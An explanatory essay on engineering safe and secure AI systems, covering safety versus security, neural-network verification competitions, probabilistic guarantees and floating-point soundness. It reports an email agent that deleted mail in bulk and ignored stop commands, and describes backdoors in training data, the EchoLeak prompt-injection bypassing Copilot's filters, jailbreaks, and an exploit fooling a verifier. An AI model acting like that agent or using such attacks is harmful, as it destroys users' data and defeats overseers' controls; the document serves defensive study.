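# The Engineering of Safe and Secure AI Systems: Verification, Containment, Protection against Tampering, and the Gap between Proof and Deployment

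## What the engineering problem is and how it differs from alignment

The engineering of safe and secure AI systems is the work of building AI software that does what people have decided it should do, keeps doing it under attack, and lets outsiders check that it does. Engineers borrow from formal methods (mathematical proof about programs), computer security, and the safety practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Alignment, a neighbouring field, is the effort to make an AI's goals and conduct match what people want or ought to want. Researchers disagree about how separable the two fields are, but a system can fail even when everyone agrees on what it should do.

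Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its files and email. The agent reads incoming messages, looks things up, and drafts and sends replies. Everyone at the company agrees that customer data must never leave the company. The system has at least seven parts, and any of them can cause a leak.

- Training data, the examples from which the model learned. Someone who slips altered examples into it can plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A certain phrase in an email might make the model attach the customer list.
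- Weights, the numbers, learned in training, that determine a neural network's behaviour. Training may have taught the rule unreliably, and anyone who can edit the file can change what the model learned.
- Inference code, the program that runs the weights on each input. A bug that mixes up two users' sessions leaks data even if every answer the model gave was fine.
- The agent framework, the ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions such as file writes or web requests. It also selects the text that goes into the model, so it can drop the rule.
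- The sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program inside it can reach. One network route left open is enough.
- The host machine underneath. An intruder with administrator rights can copy the customer file without involving the agent at all.
- The operators. Somebody adds an outside contractor to an internal mailing list, and the agent writes to the list.

Two incidents from early 2026 show that the ordinary software deserves as much suspicion as the model. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to Fortune (2026). Her real inbox was far bigger and triggered "compaction", a step that condenses the agent's running history when it gets too long. According to Yue's account,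 reproduced in Willison (2026), her original instruction was lost during that step. The agent started deleting mail in bulk, her messages telling it to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the computer.

The other incident concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's mail and documents. Companies can label emails confidential and set policies to keep Copilot away from them. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* describes a bug, identified on January 21, 2026, that let Copilot summarise such emails from the Sent and Drafts folders anyway. Microsoft responded that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. The two accounts can both be true because Microsoft's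 statement is about which people may see an email, not whether Copilot may process it.

### The basic terms

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, which someone can check the system against. Copilot violated the specification "Copilot does not process mail labelled confidential", but according to Microsoft it still met another, "No user sees mail that the user is not entitled to see".

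Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, by proof or by test; formal verification means by mathematical proof. Validation means checking that the specification captures what people need. At the imaginary company, verification might establish that no message containing an entry from the customer database ever goes to an outside address. Validation would then turn up an awkward fact: customers are themselves outside the company, so the agent can no longer send anyone their own invoice. It might also turn up that a public link to a shared folder "sends" nothing and gives away everything. (Writing good specifications is hard enough to be a subject of its own.)

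Any claim that the rule survives attack needs a threat model, which lists the attackers, abilities and access that a defence is designed to withstand. The company might plan only for strangers who can email the agent but cannot log in, in which case a bribed administrator is outside the threat model and the defence may do nothing against one. Guarantees also have a trusted base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that it does not check. Engineers who prove that the outgoing mail filter blocks every outside address still assume that the operating system and processor work correctly and that the address book is right about who counts as inside.

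Defence in depth means arranging several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. Safeguards that would rarely all fail by accident can still all fail when an attacker deliberately works through them. In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs found a flaw in Copilot that made this possible. An outsider could send an email that made the assistant pass internal data out of the company, without the recipient clicking on anything. The email used prompt injection, which is text in material a model reads that the model wrongly treats as instructions. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a study of the flaw, the attack got past a filter built to catch such text, a mechanism that removed links from answers, and a list of approved web domains.

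### Safety and security

Safety here means that the system does not cause unacceptable harm to people or the world around it. Security means that the system keeps its intended properties when someone deliberately tries to break them. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish the two by direction, with safety work protecting the surroundings from the system and security work protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish them mainly by intent, and assign accidents to safety and attacks to security.

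Lin and colleagues give an example from message transmission. Alice sends Bob a message *m* along with a checksum, a short number *S* = CRC(*m*) computed from the message by a public formula. Bob recomputes the number from the message he receives. If noise on the line has altered the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters messages deliberately, because she can write her own message and compute a matching number for it. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which Eve cannot compute without the secret key *k* that only Alice and Bob hold. In both cases Bob wants to know whether the message changed on the way, but the right tool depends on whether someone is altering messages deliberately.

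Safety engineers can also often reason from frequencies, while security engineers tend to assume the worst case within the threat model. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that would happen by accident one time in a million may happen every time for an attacker who controls the trigger. Suppose the company's agent handles a thousand emails a day, and a random one in a million makes it leak data. The company should expect a leak about once every three years, and might accept that risk. But an attacker who has worked out which email causes the leak can send it at any time.

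A system can therefore be safe but insecure. Copilot in the first half of 2025 is a fair example, at least for the Aim Labs flaw. Anyone could in principle have exploited it, but *EchoLeak* reports no exploitation in the wild. In June 2026, an OECD incident-monitor entry, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), described a similar flaw, since patched, that could let attackers use crafted web addresses to extract emails and authentication codes.

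A system can also be secure but unsafe. Suppose the company's agent takes orders only from authenticated staff, reads no outside mail and runs on a well-guarded machine. It could still pick the wrong Anna from the address book and send her the customer list, without any attack. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical system whose records are well protected against theft but whose diagnoses are biased. There was no attacker in the case of Yue's inbox either, although that doesn't show whether OpenClaw was secure.

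Separating accidents from attacks helps when people judge safeguards. Qi and colleagues argue that training chatbots to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm, even though attackers regularly talk them out of their refusals ("jailbreaking"). Some critics sometimes conclude from jailbreaks that the training is worthless, but Qi and colleagues would score it separately on accidents and on attacks. They also reject the opposite complaint, that jailbreaks hardly matter because the bomb-making advice they yield is naive. They reply that a guardrail anyone can remove has failed, even if the first people to remove it gained little, and that more capable models will later rely on the same kind of guardrail. This seems right, though it depends on the defences carrying over from one generation of models to the next.

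Security is often a precondition of safety, because an attacker who gains control of an agent can make it do harm. That may be why some people use "AI safety" to cover both. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 International AI Safety Report includes malicious use under safety, but a US National Science Foundation research programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries. Qi and colleagues worry that researchers will ask for "AI safety" rules with attacks in mind, and that officials used to the narrower sense will write rules that leave attacks out.

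### Where "AI safety engineering" came from

The phrase "artificial intelligence safety engineering" comes from a critique of machine ethics, the project of building machines that make moral judgements. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presented the critique at a conference in 2011 and published it as a book chapter two years later. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy (2013) wrote that most of the machine ethics literature argued over which moral theory to install, and that no choice could satisfy humanity as a whole because ethical norms are not universal. He added that a machine that matched human moral performance would also match human lapses. He wanted machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding", and he challenged the new field to build systems that can prove they are safe and keep proving it through thousands of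 rounds of redesigning themselves. He acknowledged that this would be difficult, since a single bug would void the guarantee and a short circuit could introduce one after the design was finished.

In Luke Muehlhauser's interview *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yampolskiy compared safety engineering to product design, where the question is whether the system strictly follows its formal specifications. His example was a military drone that may locate targets by itself but needs a human decision to fire. Muehlhauser objected that constraints might be enough for limited systems but not for a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence, which would have to want what people want. Yampolskiy agreed that safety engineering only works on systems that are not fully autonomous. He concluded that nobody should build fully autonomous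 systems, but he did not expect to persuade the world of this.

By then Yampolskiy had already co-written a different proposal, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012), an expanded version of the conference paper. It keeps the attack on machine ethics but also rejects attempts to limit advanced AI by constraining its behaviour, since a system smarter than its designers could get around the constraints. The new science would rest on "maximizing for what humans value", and its aim would be a system that starts with safe and stable goals and keeps them as it improves itself. The paper most often cited for the call to do engineering instead of ethics therefore gives engineers the task of alignment, because it asks them to build a machine with the right values and prove that it has them.

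Engineers found the division in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) more usable. The paper, which accompanied an open letter that drew more than 8,000 signatures, sorts the ways an AI system may fail into four areas of research: verification, validity, security and control. The question for verification is "Did I build the system right?" and for validity it is "Did I build the right system?" Security means preventing manipulation by unauthorised parties. Control is needed when the other three have failed, and its question is "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Yue faced this problem when she typed "stop" into her phone.

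Russell and colleagues describe a verification theorem as showing that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The theorem can be correct and the system still bad, for either of two reasons. First, the assumptions may be false in the real world. For the company, φ might include "the address book lists only employees as internal", which is untrue because the contractor is on the mailing list. Second, the requirement may be wrong. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can score well by dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. No proof can show that ψ is the right requirement, because "desirable" has no independent formal definition to compare ψ with.

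This scheme has no separate category for alignment. Russell and colleagues discuss the alignment of a powerful AI's values under validity, as a long-term version of the wrong-requirement problem. Their security category extends to attacks from within and includes "containers" for systems that might misbehave. Ten years later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, kept the two "did I build" questions almost word for word. It calls the second one validation and treats security as part of development, as one of the qualities a designer builds in. Its glossary also distinguishes the AI model from the AI system, which includes the interfaces and filters around the model. By that definition, most of the seven parts listed above belong to the system but not the model.

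### Do the two problems come apart?

The incidents so far make it easy to argue for a clean separation between the engineering problem and alignment. Nobody at Microsoft thought that a stranger's email should be able to extract a company's data. No theory of value would have fixed the confidential-label bug, and an authentication code works equally well whatever the message is about. Yampolskiy's original point, which is still a good one, was that engineers would wait forever if they had to wait for philosophers to agree. Much of the machinery, such as proof checkers, sandboxes and access controls, works the same whether the rule it enforces is good or bad, so people can build it before they agree on the rules.

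The philosopher Iason Gabriel makes the best-known case against separating the technical side of alignment from the normative side, which is the question of what the system ought to do. His *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) argues that the two are interrelated. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) summarizes his reasoning that possible targets, such as a person's instructions, preferences or well-being, differ in how costly and reliable the relevant data are, which affects which technical methods are feasible. For example, instructions are in the text that people type, while evidence about well-being may take months to arrive and be hard to interpret. A team that picks its training method first therefore rules out some targets, perhaps without noticing.

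The influence also runs the other way. Russell and colleagues wrote that deciding what "good behavior" means is tied to which engineering techniques exist and how reliable they are, since a car cannot use a standard that it cannot compute in time. MIRI argued in an essay on research priorities that verification will not establish safety if we have a poor understanding of what kind of system we want. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) accepts that the split is convenient for narrowing a research paper but finds that it hides how the two sides interact.

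Researchers also disagree about how much of AI safety the methods of safety engineering can cover. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that these methods are used too little. Developers now write "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough, about the alignment of their models, but these depart from much of what the aerospace and nuclear industries have learned about writing such arguments. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to treating the whole field as a branch of safety engineering, and argues that it should include any work that aims to reduce harm from AI, including harms involving bias, misinformation and privacy. I don't think these views conflict. Aviation's methods can be the right ones for an email agent's mail filter without being all that safety requires.

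These two positions can both be right, since aviation's methods can suit the agent's mail filter without covering everything people mean by safety.

How cleanly the engineering problem separates from alignment probably depends on the rule. If the company forbids the agent to write to any outside address, a few lines of code outside the model can enforce that without raising any question of values. But the company wants the agent to answer customers, so something has to judge whether a message to one customer discloses anything about another, even in paraphrase. That will probably be a learned model, and whether its judgements match the company's is an alignment question, even though the rule has not changed. The more useful the agent is, the more enforcing the rule depends on this kind of judgement.

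Yue's inbox is a mixed case for the same reason. The framework lost the instruction, which is an ordinary software fault. But a human assistant who had forgotten the instruction would hopefully still have asked before deleting someone's email. Better judgement in the model might have prevented the deletion, and a lock on the delete command would have prevented it regardless of the model's judgement.

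## Proving properties of a neural network

If a company relies on a learned model to judge whether a message discloses customer data, it would like the model to be right about every message, including the ones nobody has tried. For some neural networks, a program can prove statements of this form. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, set the problem out as a search for a bad case. The network is a function *f* that turns one list of numbers into another. An engineer chooses a set *D* of inputs and a property *P* that the output must have, and the verifier looks for an input in *D* whose output violates *P*. Anyone can check such a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier can show that there is no counterexample, it has proved that

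*f*(*x*) satisfies *P* for every *x* in *D*.

The proof does not show that *P* is the right property to want.

Engineers usually want such a proof because of adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that alter the network's answer. Szegedy and colleagues made a well-trained network misclassify an image by changing it in a way people could hardly see (recounted in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). To rule this out for one image, an engineer lets *D* be the set of all images that differ from it by at most ε in every colour value, and *P* be the property that the correct label still gets the highest score.

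Testing cannot rule out a counterexample in *D*, because there are too many pictures to check. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and if each may stay the same or move up or down by one step on a scale of 255, *D* contains up to 3^3072 pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. Attackers search it with methods such as projected gradient descent, which uses the network's own gradients to change the picture repeatedly in the direction that most lowers the network's score for the correct answer. This search can miss a counterexample. A proof would settle whether one exists, but only for that picture and that ε.

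### From interval bounds to exact answers

Most networks in this field have layers of neurons that each compute a weighted sum *z* of earlier values and pass on ReLU(*z*), which is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a very small one, with inputs x1 and x2 that each lie between 0 and 1:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 − h2 + 0.5

The claim to prove is that y never falls below 0.5.

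The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so h1 does too. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. The worst combination is h1 = 0 with h2 = 1, which gives y ≥ −0.5. This bound is true but too weak, because no input produces that combination. h1 is 0 only when both inputs are 0, but h2 is 1 only when x1 is 1. Interval bounds miss this because they do not account for the fact that the two neurons share their inputs.

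Linear relaxation keeps that connection by bounding each neuron with a linear formula in the inputs. Since x1 + x2 is never negative, h1 is exactly x1 + x2. h2 is harder to bound because x1 − x2 can have either sign and ReLU has a kink at zero. But between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, so h2 ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5. Putting this into the formula for y gives y ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2. The lower bound on y is therefore 0, which is better than −0.5 but still not enough.

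Branch and bound splits the problem at the kink:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 is exactly x1 − x2, and y = 2·x2 + 0.5.
- If x1 < x2, then h2 is 0, and y = x1 + x2 + 0.5.

Neither expression can fall below 0.5, and every input belongs to one of the two cases, so the claim holds. With interval bounds alone, splitting does not help. When x1 ≥ x2, h1 still ranges from 0 to 2 and h2 from 0 to 1, so the bound stays at −0.5.

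In a larger network, the verifier repeats this for one neuron after another, building a tree of cases. At each point in the tree it computes bounds, and it drops the branch if they rule out a violation. Elsaleh and colleagues save some of this work when an engineer runs several related checks, for example when searching for the largest ε for which a picture is safe. Their program records each combination of neuron states it rules out. A combination that is impossible for some *D* is also impossible for any smaller *D*, so the program can skip it in later checks of a smaller *D*. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

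An engineer can also give the whole problem to an exact solver, a general-purpose program for optimisation or logic. The engineer encodes h2 using a switch *a* that must be 0 or 1 and the constraints h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≤ *a* and h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + (1 − *a*). These force h2 to equal x1 − x2 when *a* = 1 and 0 when *a* = 0. The solver then finds the smallest possible y, which is 0.5, and an input that produces it, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

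All of these methods are sound in theory, meaning that they never verify a false property. Interval bounds and linear relaxation may give no answer, but exact solvers and branch and bound will give one for a ReLU network, given enough time.

### How hard the problem is

Verification may take a very long time. Elsaleh and colleagues note that it is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs and similar functions, which places it in a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that illustrates why. The benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns logic puzzles into neural networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or not-b or c", and deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all is a standard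 NP-complete problem.

In the translation, true is 1 and false is 0. The neuron ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) outputs 1 if the example condition fails and 0 if it holds. One output of the network can be 1 minus the sum of these neurons, which reaches 1 only if every condition holds. Two more neurons per variable can exclude values between 0 and 1 by computing *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether this network's output reaches 1 could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

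The result describes the worst case, and many practical questions are much easier. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, have 300 neurons each, so in principle there are 2^300 combinations of neuron states. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original checks on these networks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The bounds ruled out nearly all of the combinations, so the tools didn't have to check them one by one.

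The difficulty of verifying a network depends most on how many neurons can still have either sign after the bounds are computed. ReLUSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it has more such neurons but computes exactly the same function. On a benchmark built this way, the strongest tool of 2025 settled 78% of the questions, and another good one, PyRAT, settled only 35%. Developers can also train networks to be easy to verify. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tool CORA needed 412 seconds to verify a robot navigation controller with standard training, but about 2 seconds to verify one trained for the same task on whole sets of inputs at once.

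### What the verifiers can do

The main public measure of progress is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout or "unknown". The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

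The 2025 edition had 25 benchmarks and seven ranked tools. The ranking used only the 16 benchmarks that at least half the participants had voted for, each worth up to 100 points, so a perfect score was 1,600. Kaulen and colleagues give two sets of scores because rounding made some counterexamples work on one machine and fail on another. Under the strict score, a counterexample must violate the property with no margin of error when the organisers rerun it, while the tolerant score allows a margin of one millionth.

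| Tool | 2025 strict score | 2025 tolerant score | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 3 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 12 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines most of the methods above. It uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds, tunes the slopes of the bounding lines to make the bounds as tight as possible, and includes the constraints from each split when computing the bounds. For smaller networks, it can also call an exact solver. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this design.

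*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 questions. The organisers presented the results on July 24. α,β-CROWN won again, and a newcomer, Vibecheck, came second. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for a counterexample, tries linear bounds, and stops if neither works. It came ninth, ahead of four other tools, which suggests that a fair number of the benchmark questions are no longer difficult.

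The networks range in size from a few hundred parameters (the learned numbers), through about 13,000 for the ACAS Xu networks, to 138 million for VGGNet16, an image classifier. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about VGGNet16, but some of them let only a single pixel vary, so the result doesn't show that verification works in general for networks of that size. On two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, where every pixel could vary, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 questions within the time limit.

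The benchmark closest to a language model is harder still for its size. It uses two vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models and have at most 76,000 parameters each. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The task was to prove that a picture's classification would stay the same if each of its colour values changed by at most one step out of 255. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 cases and left the rest open. The organisers had removed the easy cases beforehand, so the success rate on ordinary pictures would be higher. However, the transformers classified only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly.

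### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program, and most of these results depend on its code being correct. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but a reported proof usually comes with nothing that can be checked independently. Competitions normally catch a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, so a false proof would go unnoticed if all the tools shared the same error or none of them could find a counterexample.

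SoundnessBench addresses this with 50 questions, set up in 2025, that each contain a planted counterexample the usual gradient search has trouble finding, so "proved" is always the wrong answer. NeuralSAT, second in the overall ranking, reported 12 of the 50 as proved, and CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but its own developers had proposed the benchmark.

Under the tolerant rule, NeuralSAT and CORA lost 150 points for each of these false proofs and ended at −1,500 and −2,700. Under the strict rule, they lost nothing and earned points for the same answers, while α,β-CROWN earned points for refuting them. At least some of the violations must therefore have been so small that rounding determined whether they counted. SoundnessBench says that any claimed proof "likely" indicates a bug in the verifier. That is reasonable, but these results don't show whether the errors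 came from faulty logic or faulty arithmetic.

SAT ReLU gives cleaner evidence because its makers know the answer to every puzzle, half of them satisfiable and half not. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA got all 100 right. PyRAT, nnenum and NNV left many unanswered but made no mistakes. SobolBox got 10 right and 33 wrong. It samples inputs and looks for extremes near them, and its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound", so the errors weren't a bug in the usual sense. They show that sampling can miss bad inputs when those inputs are rare and isolated.

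The competition's scoring does not entirely discourage guessing. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's score on average if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, SobolBox earned 6,950 points despite 21 penalties under the strict rule, and it had 403 penalties under the tolerant rule. A developer who wants to know whether an aircraft controller is safe should probably care more about a tool's count of wrong answers than about its rank.

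For 2026, the organisers changed how they check counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues explain that the input must now lie exactly in *D*. If the output violates the property only within a margin of one ten-thousandth, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. This is fairer to tools that reason about exact arithmetic, though a wrong proof can go unpenalised in a borderline case.

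A better remedy would be for verifiers to produce proofs that a much smaller program can check, so that most of the verifier's code would not need to be trusted. Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. It seems more pressing now that an AI system has written the code of the second-best verifier, because checkable proofs remove the need to trust a verifier's author, whether human or AI.

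### Controllers that act on the world

So far the network has produced one output and stopped. A network that steers a car or aircraft affects its own next input, and the property usually concerns what happens over several seconds. Verifying this "closed loop" requires equations for the physical system as well as the network. The tool starts with the set of all possible initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system could reach by the next moment, then repeats this from the new set. Each step adds some states that the system can't actually reach, and the next step starts from those as well.

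In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues reported on four tools and 12 such problems. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed, and the car in front suddenly brakes. All four tools proved that, for a small range of starting positions and speeds, the controlled car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. None took longer than 3.2 seconds. Three of the tools also showed that a simple airplane controller can leave its safe region.

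Other problems remain unsolved even though their networks have at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than the largest in VNN-COMP. One is a spacecraft-docking controller with two layers of 256 neurons. It appears safe in simulation, but the set of reachable states that CORA computes grows uncontrollably within the 40 seconds the proof has to cover. JuliaReach, another of the four tools, could prove the property only after the range of starting speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety rule, because the controller and the physics are fairly simple.

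The verdict also depends on what the engineer assumes about everything outside the network. In one problem, a system tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. CORA and CROWN-Reach, another of the four tools, proved that an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second stays clear if the pilot always picks the middle permitted acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst. In a problem about balancing a pendulum, three tools verified the controller and the fourth, immrax, refuted it. The results differed because immrax modelled a controller that reacts continuously, while the others modelled one that updates 20 times a second.

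### What language models get instead

Developers of the leading closed language models rarely publish their models' sizes, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. Faster verifiers will narrow this gap, but probably not soon enough to matter for models of Kimi K2's size.

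Even with unlimited computing power, it would be unclear what to choose for *D*. A picture has neighbours that look the same to a person, but the sentences that mean the same as "send me the customer list" are not within ε of it in any obvious sense. One of the VNN-COMP benchmarks, safeNLP, tries to address this. It takes a sentence, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human, and generates variants with typos, changed words and rephrasings. A language model turns each variant into a point in 30-dimensional space, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the points. The verifier then checks the smallest box that contains all the variants. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 boxes, proving 433 and refuting 647.

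Proving a box does not verify the language model that produces the points, and a rephrasing that nobody generated can land outside the box. Refuting a box may not reveal a real failure, because the bad point inside it may not correspond to any sentence. Still, a company could use a small verified classifier of this kind as one filter in front of a larger model.

For the large model itself, some guarantees limit the probability of a violation instead of ruling violations out. One approach puts bounds on the distribution of a model's outputs. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (or piece of a word), so a program can explore the tree of possible answers and add up their probabilities. If it has found answers with a total probability of 90% that obey the rule and answers with a total of 4% that break it, the remaining 6% is unexplored, and the chance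 of a violation lies between 4% and 10%. This is a proof, and more computing time narrows the range. But it holds for only one prompt, and the number of possible prompts is astronomically large. Even with a small chance of violation per message, a company that sends thousands of messages will eventually see violations.

A confidence interval on the failure rate covers many prompts, but without certainty. If testers draw *n* emails at random from the agent's normal traffic and see no leak, they can be 95% confident that the true leak rate is below about 3/*n*. With 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound is about 3 leaks per 10,000 emails, or one every three days for an agent that handles a thousand a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean tests. The bound applies only to emails drawn from the same traffic as the test emails, so it does not cover attacks.

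Some verification tools now offer a related method called conformal inference. The tool runs the network on, say, 999 sample inputs, measures how far each output lies from a predicted value, and takes the 990th smallest distance as its bound. The output for a new input from the same source will then fall within that bound with a probability of at least 99%. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) added this method to their verifier NNV for networks that exact methods cannot handle, and used it on large networks that outline regions in lung X-rays. Since the method only has to run the network, the computation it needs does not depend on the architecture, and in principle it should work for language models too.

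The difference between such a guarantee and a proof may already have shown up at VNN-COMP. In 2025, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved on the image classifiers with up to 3.8 million parameters, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN. Under the tolerant rule, 19 of NNV's 190 claims were false. They likely came from its sampling mode, because its exact methods struggle with networks of this size. An error rate of 10% might be tolerable for a screening tool, but it is too high for the results to be called verified.

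Randomised smoothing comes closest to a guarantee against an attacker. In its original form for images, the developer adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets a share *p* of more than half, no change to the image of Euclidean size below σ·Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The developer doesn't need to examine the network's internals, so the method works on networks of any size.

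For text, the developer can hide words at random instead of adding noise. Suppose the company's agent has a filter that flags suspicious emails. The filter checks many copies of each email, and in each copy every word has a 90% chance of being hidden. It flags the email if it flags most of the copies. If an attacker replaces three words, all three will be hidden in 0.9³, or about 73%, of the copies, so those copies are unchanged. The attack can therefore shift the vote by at most 27 percentage points. If the filter would have flagged the original email in 78% of copies, it will still flag the altered one.

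The guarantee applies only to the voting filter, not to the underlying model, and a filter that sees only a tenth of the words will make more mistakes on ordinary mail. In practice the developer also has to estimate the 78% from a limited number of copies, so the result comes with a confidence level. The worst problem for an email agent is the three-word limit. It makes sense if the attacker can only slightly alter someone else's message, but a stranger who emails the company writes the whole message.

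## Why a proof about a network can fail for the running program

Suppose the company puts a small verified classifier in front of its email agent, and the proof about the classifier is correct. The proof is usually about a function on real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The program on the server uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it rounds the result of almost every operation. These rounding errors can make the program violate a property that holds for the function.

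A double-precision number holds 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Just above 2^53, only even numbers fit. A computer that adds 1 to 2^53 has to round the result, and by default it rounds back down to 2^53. Working from left to right, it gets:

- 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0
- 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic both answers are 1. The result depends on precision as well as order, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Neural networks largely compute long sums, and graphics processors (GPUs) split these sums into parts and combine them in whatever order is fastest.

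Even simple properties can fail this way. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign(*x*) = *x*/(|*x*| + 1) never decreases as *x* grows. But a one-line C version in 32-bit arithmetic returns 0.9375 for *x* = 15 and 0.93749994 for an *x* about three millionths larger.

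### Theoretical and practical soundness

Rounding errors can lead a verifier to certify a network wrongly. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, a verifier meant to give exact answers. They dimmed a picture until MIPVerify only just certified it as robust, then used MIPVerify to find the nearby picture that came closest to changing the network's answer. They made random changes of about one part in five million to that picture until rounding errors changed the answer, even though MIPVerify had ruled this out. Jia and Rinard tried five ways of computing the same network layer, and each needed its own search because its rounding errors followed a different pattern.

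One response is to make the verifier's own arithmetic more careful, for example by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this protects the wrong claim. Let *f*(*x*; θ) be the network with weights θ, arranged so that the property holds when the output is at least 0. A verifier is theoretically sound if it answers "true" only when

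*f*(*x*; θ) ≥ 0 for every *x* in *D*.

The deployed network is a different object, *r*(*x*; θ, *E*), where *E* stands for the environment: the hardware, the libraries, the precision and the order of operations. Since the order can change from run to run, *r* is the set of all outputs that have some chance of occurring. A verifier is practically sound if it answers "true" only when

*z* ≥ 0 for every *z* in *r*(*x*; θ, *E*) and every *x* in *D* that the computer can represent.

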